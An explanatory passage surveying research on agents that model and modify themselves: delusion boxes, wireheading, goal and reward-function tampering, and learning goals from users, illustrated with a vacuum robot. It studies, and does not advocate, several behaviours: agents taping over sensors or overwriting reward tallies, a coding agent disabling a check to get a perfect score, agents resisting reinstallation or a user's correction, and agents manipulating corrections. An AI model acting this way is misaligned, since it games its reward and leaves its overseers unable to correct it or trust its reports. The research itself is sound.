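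Self-AIXI still treats itself and its environment as separate. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines them. Its agents consider possible universes, each a description of how the agent and everything around it develop together, including how the agent learns. The agent uses a single model to predict both its own actions and its next observations, so it can learn about other agents from its own behaviour and about itself from theirs.

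An agent's beliefs about how a copy of itself will act can change what the agent does. Suppose two copies of an agent play a game in which each receives 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 5 points and the other receives nothing. In standard game theory, each copy should defect, because defecting brings more points whatever the other does. But if an agent believes there is a probability p that its copy will make the same choice it does, it expects 3p points from cooperating and 5 − 4p from defecting, so it cooperates when p is above 5/7, or about 71%.

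Critics of this reasoning can object that one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues defend the reasoning by arguing that similar agents tend to behave similarly in similar situations. They also prove that an agent that favours simpler universes will always expect some similarity between itself and its surroundings, because describing two similar agents takes less information than describing two different ones.

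Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to design agents whose hypotheses include the true universe, with the agents themselves in it. The agents' predictions of themselves and each other converge on the truth. This is consistent with Breuer's theorem, because predicting actions and observations doesn't require distinguishing every internal state. Meulemans and colleagues see the framework as a useful theoretical model of current AI agents built on networks that predict both actions and observations. But those networks run on finite computers without reflective oracles, so the convergence proof doesn't apply to them.

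## What happens when an agent can change its own goals, rewards or sensors?

The idealised agents in the last section model themselves but can't change their goals. In a real machine, the goal or reward function is usually a stored program, and a machine that can write files may be able to alter it. A machine with an arm can cover its own camera. Russell and Norvig keep the performance standard out of the agent's reach, and Chentanez and colleagues put the critic in the internal environment, but an agent may find a way around either. One of the coding agents that rewrote their own scaffolds got a perfect score by disabling the check on its behaviour.

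Whether an agent has any reason to do this depends on what it values.

### Four things an agent can value

In the agent-environment model, a utility function can assign numbers to states of the environment, the agent's observations, its actions or its own internal states. A designer could give the vacuum robot any of these four kinds of utility function.

| What the robot values | Example | Easiest way to score well |
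|---|---|---|
| Environment states | Clean squares | Clean the floor |
| Observations | Readings of Clean | Put tape over the dust sensor |
| Actions | Suck commands | Send Suck over and over, wherever it is |
| Internal states | A high number in its tally of squares cleaned | Overwrite the tally |

Suppose the robot has 20 steps in a large, dirty room, and each square takes two steps, one to suck up the dirt and one to move on. If it cleans, it gets ten clean squares and ten readings of Clean. If it spends the first step taping over its dust sensor, which then always reads Clean, it gets 19 readings of Clean and no clean squares. A robot that values readings should therefore use the tape, while one that values clean squares should leave the sensor alone and has a reason to maintain it, because false readings would make it miss dirt.

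The tape doesn't help a robot that values Suck commands, since the readings don't affect its score. A robot that values its tally can overwrite that number, or use the tape if its program computes the tally from the readings.

These categories depend on what counts as part of the agent. If the agent is the control program, the battery is part of its environment, and a program that values the battery's actual charge has no reason to tamper with the gauge. The homeostatic agents described earlier could increase their reward by tampering with the gauge because they computed that reward from its reading.

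It can be hard to tell from behaviour which of these an agent values. A robot that values readings of Clean may clean just as well as one that values clean floors, until it finds the tape and can get the reading without cleaning.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied agents that can write their own observations. They imagined a device called a delusion box between the agent and the rest of its environment:

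oₜ = dₜ(oᵉₜ)

Here oᵉₜ is the observation the environment sends, oₜ is the observation the agent receives, and dₜ is a program the agent writes for the box as part of its action. At first the box passes everything on unchanged. The agents don't know about the box in advance, but Ring and Orseau assume that the agents have explored enough to think the box likely exists.

They compared four agents based on AIXI, which differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future.

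| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward signal in its observations | Yes, to output the maximum reward at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Early completion of a goal defined by its observations | Yes, to output the shortest sequence that satisfies the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to output a sequence that is easy to predict |
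| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible environments it can rule out | Not consistently, because the box hides the environment it wants to learn about |

The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Suppose it gives the box a probability P, and expects an average reward of r if it has a box but leaves it alone. Rewards range from 0 to 1. Programming the box brings an expected reward of at least P, while leaving it alone brings at most Pr + (1 − P), even if the agent would get perfect rewards in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once

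P > 1/(2 − r)

and possibly sooner. For r = 0.5, the threshold is 67%.

The goal-seeking agent may need much less evidence, because each extra step halves the value of its goal. If the goal takes ten steps to reach in the real environment but three observations would satisfy it, the agent uses the box once it gives the box a probability above 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%.

An agent that values its observations has a reason to falsify them when it can write a high-scoring one for itself. The knowledge-seeking agent's utility also depends on its observations, but it can't do this, because it learns nothing new about the environment behind the box from an observation it has written.

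Ring and Orseau argue for most of this informally rather than proving it. Their claim about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only a version that already knows its environment, though they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for a general AI, but an agent that avoids deceiving itself isn't necessarily useful to anyone else. For example, a knowledge-seeking vacuum robot would look for things it couldn't predict, so it might have little reason to keep a floor clean, because a clean floor is fairly predictable.

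Bill Hibbard suggested a different answer in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which is to keep the original goal but apply it to the agent's model of the world. A robot designed this way uses its observations to estimate which squares are clean, then scores that estimate. If it programs the box to report a clean floor, its model still represents the floor behind the box as dirty, so its score doesn't rise.

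This works only if the model is accurate. If the robot doesn't understand that tape blocks its sensor, it may apply the tape by accident and conclude that the floor is clean. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short reply to Ring and Orseau, accepts this but argues that an agent with an inaccurate model has simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. This is a fair answer for large errors, but an agent could still have a good model of pistols and floors and a bad one of its own sensors.

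In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy (2013) surveyed proposals for preventing wireheading, a term from neuroscience for stimulating the brain's reward centre directly. He concluded that the problem remained unsolved for rational, self-improving machines above a certain level of ability.

### When the environment can rewrite the agent

An agent that controls its own observations is still at risk if its program can change. In a companion paper, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, Orseau and Ring let agents rewrite their own programs. Such an agent can become "mortal", meaning that it may turn itself into a program that no longer pursues its goal.

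Ring and Orseau then allowed the environment to rewrite the agent too. At each step, the agent outputs an action, a program for the delusion box and a proposed next version of its own code. The environment returns an observation and the code that will run, which may differ from the proposal.

For comparison, they defined a survival agent, which scores 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. In a simple case they considered, a reinforcement-learning agent either keeps its original code or becomes a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets its own reward to zero. The agent can use the box to get a reward of 1 at every step if it keeps its original code, but it gets nothing as a simpleton. The reinforcement-learning agent therefore has the same rewards and the same best policy as the survival agent.

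A vacuum robot that had taken control of its reward would no longer have a reason to clean. It would have a strong reason to stop its owner from reinstalling its software, even without a separate instruction to protect itself.

The survival agent can also become too cautious. Suppose an environment deletes the agent's code for one step whenever it takes a certain action. Once the agent considers this likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it won't find out if the danger later passes.

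The prediction-seeking agent has to replace its observations with predictable ones to use the box, so it can't watch for threats at the same time. The goal-seeking agent usually has the same problem, although it might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its code, because a simpleton can't learn much, but it has to explore the world to score well.

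### Three ways to score a changed goal

These results don't show whether an agent would change the goal itself. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that it would not, because an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if its future versions also pursue that goal. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned this argument into theorems and found that it holds only for certain agents.

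In this model, each action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other chooses the utility function or policy the agent will use at the next step. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification. A Q-learning agent, for example, changes its estimates, but it follows one fixed rule for turning its whole history into actions.

Everitt and colleagues define three agents by how they calculate the value of a choice at step t:

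Hedonistic: E_old[Σₖ≥ₜ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₖ₊₁(hₖ)]

Ignorant: E_old[Σₖ≥ₜ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ)]

Realistic: E_new[Σₖ≥ₜ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ)]

Here hₖ is the history up to step k, γ is the discount factor and uₜ is the utility function at step t. E_old averages over futures in which the agent's current policy keeps choosing its actions even after a modification, while E_new averages over futures in which the modified policy takes over.

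The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the goal it will have at that step. The ignorant agent uses its current goal but ignores that a modification would change its behaviour. The realistic agent uses its current goal and predicts what its modified self would do.

Suppose the vacuum robot can either clean, which produces 10 units of cleaning, or rewrite its goal so that idling scores 100. The rewrite takes no time, and afterwards the robot would idle.

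| Robot | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic, using the future goal | 10 | 100 | Rewrite the goal |
| Ignorant, using the present goal and expecting to clean anyway | 10 | 10 | Either |
| Realistic, using the present goal and expecting to idle | 10 | 0 | Keep the goal and clean |

If the robot rewrites its goal to reward idling, it will clean nothing, whatever it expected. The hedonistic robot predicts this and still prefers the rewrite, because it judges the future by the goal it will have then. The realistic robot would refuse even if the new goal gave a million points for idling, because those points don't count under its present goal.

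Everitt and colleagues prove a general result for each agent:

- For a hedonistic agent, the best policy is to adopt a utility function that gives every situation the maximum score. No other policy can do better.
- An ignorant agent is indifferent to modifications, so it may make one that ruins its performance.
- A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only ever adopt policies that do equally well by its original goal.

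The last result still allows a realistic agent to make some changes, such as replacing its code with a faster program that behaves the same way. *Model-based Utility Functions* had already described an agent that would not modify its utility function, but that agent changed itself only when it expected a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues showed that a realistic agent's goal is safe even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily.

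The theorem covers changes to the agent's goal, but not changes to the information the agent uses to judge whether it has met that goal. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface, with rewards for legal moves and for winning. A bug lets it send a command that changes its utility function to a constant 1. A realistic agent wouldn't send the command, because doing so would make its future self stop trying to win. But the theorem doesn't rule out the agent altering the chess program to receive rewards for games it hasn't won. Similarly, a realistic robot that values readings of Clean would keep that goal but still tape over its sensor.

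### The agent has to predict its modified self correctly

The realistic robot turns down the rewrite because it correctly predicts it would idle afterwards. Everitt and colleagues assume the agent knows what each modification will do, and call relaxing this assumption an important next step. But as the previous section explained, even an agent that has its own code may not know what the code will do.

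An agent can judge a change by its present goal, as the theorem requires, and still make itself worse on average if it overestimates the chance that the change will work. Suppose a software change would raise the robot's output from 10 units to 12 if it works and reduce it to zero if it fails. The robot gives the change a 90% chance of working, so it expects 10.8 units and installs it. If the actual chance is 70%, the average output is 8.4 units, less than the original 10.

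One safeguard is to require the agent to prove that a change is good before making it. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) explains why this is difficult. If the agent's system for reasoning about its successors is too powerful, it becomes inconsistent, and the agent may approve changes that are obviously bad. If the system is too weak, the agent can't approve even changes that are obviously good.

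### How small errors can grow

The theorem also assumes that the agent starts with the best possible policy. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if the policy is only nearly optimal. They define an ε-optimiser as an agent whose choices are never worth more than ε less than the best available, counting all future rewards with discounting. For a self-modifying agent that satisfies this condition at the start, the expected loss of future value at step t can be as large as

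min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

The second term is the most that any agent can lose, because rewards range from 0 to 1 per step. The first term grows exponentially with time because the agent, when choosing its action at step 1, discounts a loss at step t by a factor of γᵗ⁻¹.

For example, let the discount factor γ be 0.9 and the margin of error ε be 0.1. A robot that earns 1 point for every step of cleaning can earn at most 10 discounted points. Suppose it adopts a program that cleans for 44 steps and then idles forever. Measured from the first step, the loss is only 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.097 points, which is within the margin. Measured from step 45, however, the loss is the full 10 points, so a robot that couldn't modify itself and had to keep choosing within the same margin would not start idling then.

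Other kinds of error don't grow this way. Tětek and colleagues also considered agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world or the wrong discount factor. If the utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 per step, for instance, the loss is at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, however late one measures it. The agent has no reason to make its goal worse, since it judges every change by a goal that is nearly right. But the result on wrong beliefs covers only beliefs about what the agent observes in the world, so it doesn't apply to the robot that misjudged its software change.

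The exponential loss is a worst case. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and that nobody can correct it, and they don't claim that every such agent would do this badly. The loss matters only to someone who cares more about the distant future than the agent does. If the discount factor reflects what the designer wants, the robot has lost only 0.097, but if the designer used discounting just to make planning easier, the later idling is a serious failure.

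Knowing its own margin of error might help the agent. Tětek and colleagues point out that the agent's reasoning about that margin would be subject to the same error, but they suggest studying agents that can reason more precisely about their limits.

### Scoring the future with the current reward function

Reinforcement-learning agents usually receive their rewards from a separate program, which can change while they work. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways for an agent to interfere with this process. The agent can alter the reward function, for instance by editing its code or influencing the feedback that trains it. It can also alter the information the function receives, as it does with a delusion box.

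For the first problem, they analyse a remedy that they trace to Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines. A standard agent tries to maximise Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state at step t and Θₜ is the setting of the reward function at that step. Under current-reward-function optimisation, an agent deciding at step k maximises

Σₜ>ₖ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

It scores every future state with the reward function it has now, so changing the function can't directly raise the score.

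But the agent's later behaviour would still depend on its reward function at that time. Everitt and colleagues compare an agent that plans for this with one that chooses as if its current reward function would control all its future actions. They use a small grid containing rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. A user standing in the grid corrects the mistake if the agent passes by. The agent can also change the rewards itself by stepping on certain squares.

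| Agent | Treatment of its reward function | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Changes it to reward both objects | Rocks and diamonds |
| Current reward function, planning for later changes | Avoids the user and the special squares | Rocks |
| Current reward function, ignoring later changes | Doesn't avoid the user or use the special squares | Diamonds, after the user's correction |

If the standard agent brings one rock and one diamond to the goal area, it receives 2 points. The intended reward function would give it 1 point for the diamond and take away 1 for the rock, leaving zero.

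The agent that plans ahead behaves like the realistic agent in the 2016 paper. It protects its reward function from accidents and from its own tampering. The main objection to preserving goals is that the agent also resists a person's attempts to correct a mistake in that function. The 2016 paper raised two related problems. An agent that learns its goal by updating its utility function may modify itself to stop learning. An agent designed to explore at random may remove that behaviour because exploration lowers its expected score.

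The agent that ignores later changes accepts the correction because it doesn't consider that a new reward function would change its behaviour, so it has no reason to seek the change or prevent it. The ignorant robot was indifferent to rewriting its goal for much the same reason. But this indifference also means that the agent doesn't protect its reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function or to let the user change it.

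An agent that ignores future changes can also waste effort. It may spend several steps bringing rocks to the goal area, then have to remove them after the correction, even if the correction was predictable.

Both designs also assume that the reward function does not affect the world directly and that it rewards states of the world, not its own future settings. The first assumption fails if, for example, other agents can read the reward function, because an agent may then change its function to convince them that it will cooperate. The design that plans ahead also assumes that the reward function carries no information about how the world will change. Otherwise, the agent might alter the function just to learn from the user's reaction. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions may not fully hold in many settings.

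### Learning the goal from the user

An agent can plan for corrections without resisting them if it treats them as evidence about a goal that it can't change. Suppose the vacuum robot's goal is to clean whichever room its owner wants clean, and it assigns equal probability to the hall and the kitchen. Cleaning the right room earns 10 points and cleaning the wrong one earns none, so guessing earns 5 points on average. If asking the owner loses 1 point because it takes time, and the owner answers correctly, the robot gets 9. The robot therefore has a reason to ask, and it gains nothing by changing the answer. In the grid, such an agent goes to the user as soon as possible if it knows the correction is trustworthy.

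Such an agent may still go too far to get an answer. Everitt and colleagues mention that it might forcefully interrogate the user. The agent also needs a rule for interpreting what people tell it. The designer has to supply this rule, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't use it to check its interpretation. With a bad rule, the agent could trust a correction that it had manipulated.

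Another approach avoids specifying this rule. The agent estimates what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, and then maximises that function. In the grid, the safe policy might be to go to the user and stay there. The user would then have corrected the function to favour diamonds, so the agent collects diamonds. Tampering with its actual reward function can't change what would have happened under the safe policy. But to make the estimate, the agent has to learn how the user corrects it, and the user must respond the same way in the real and imagined situations. Everitt and colleagues warn that both approaches can require a lot of computation.
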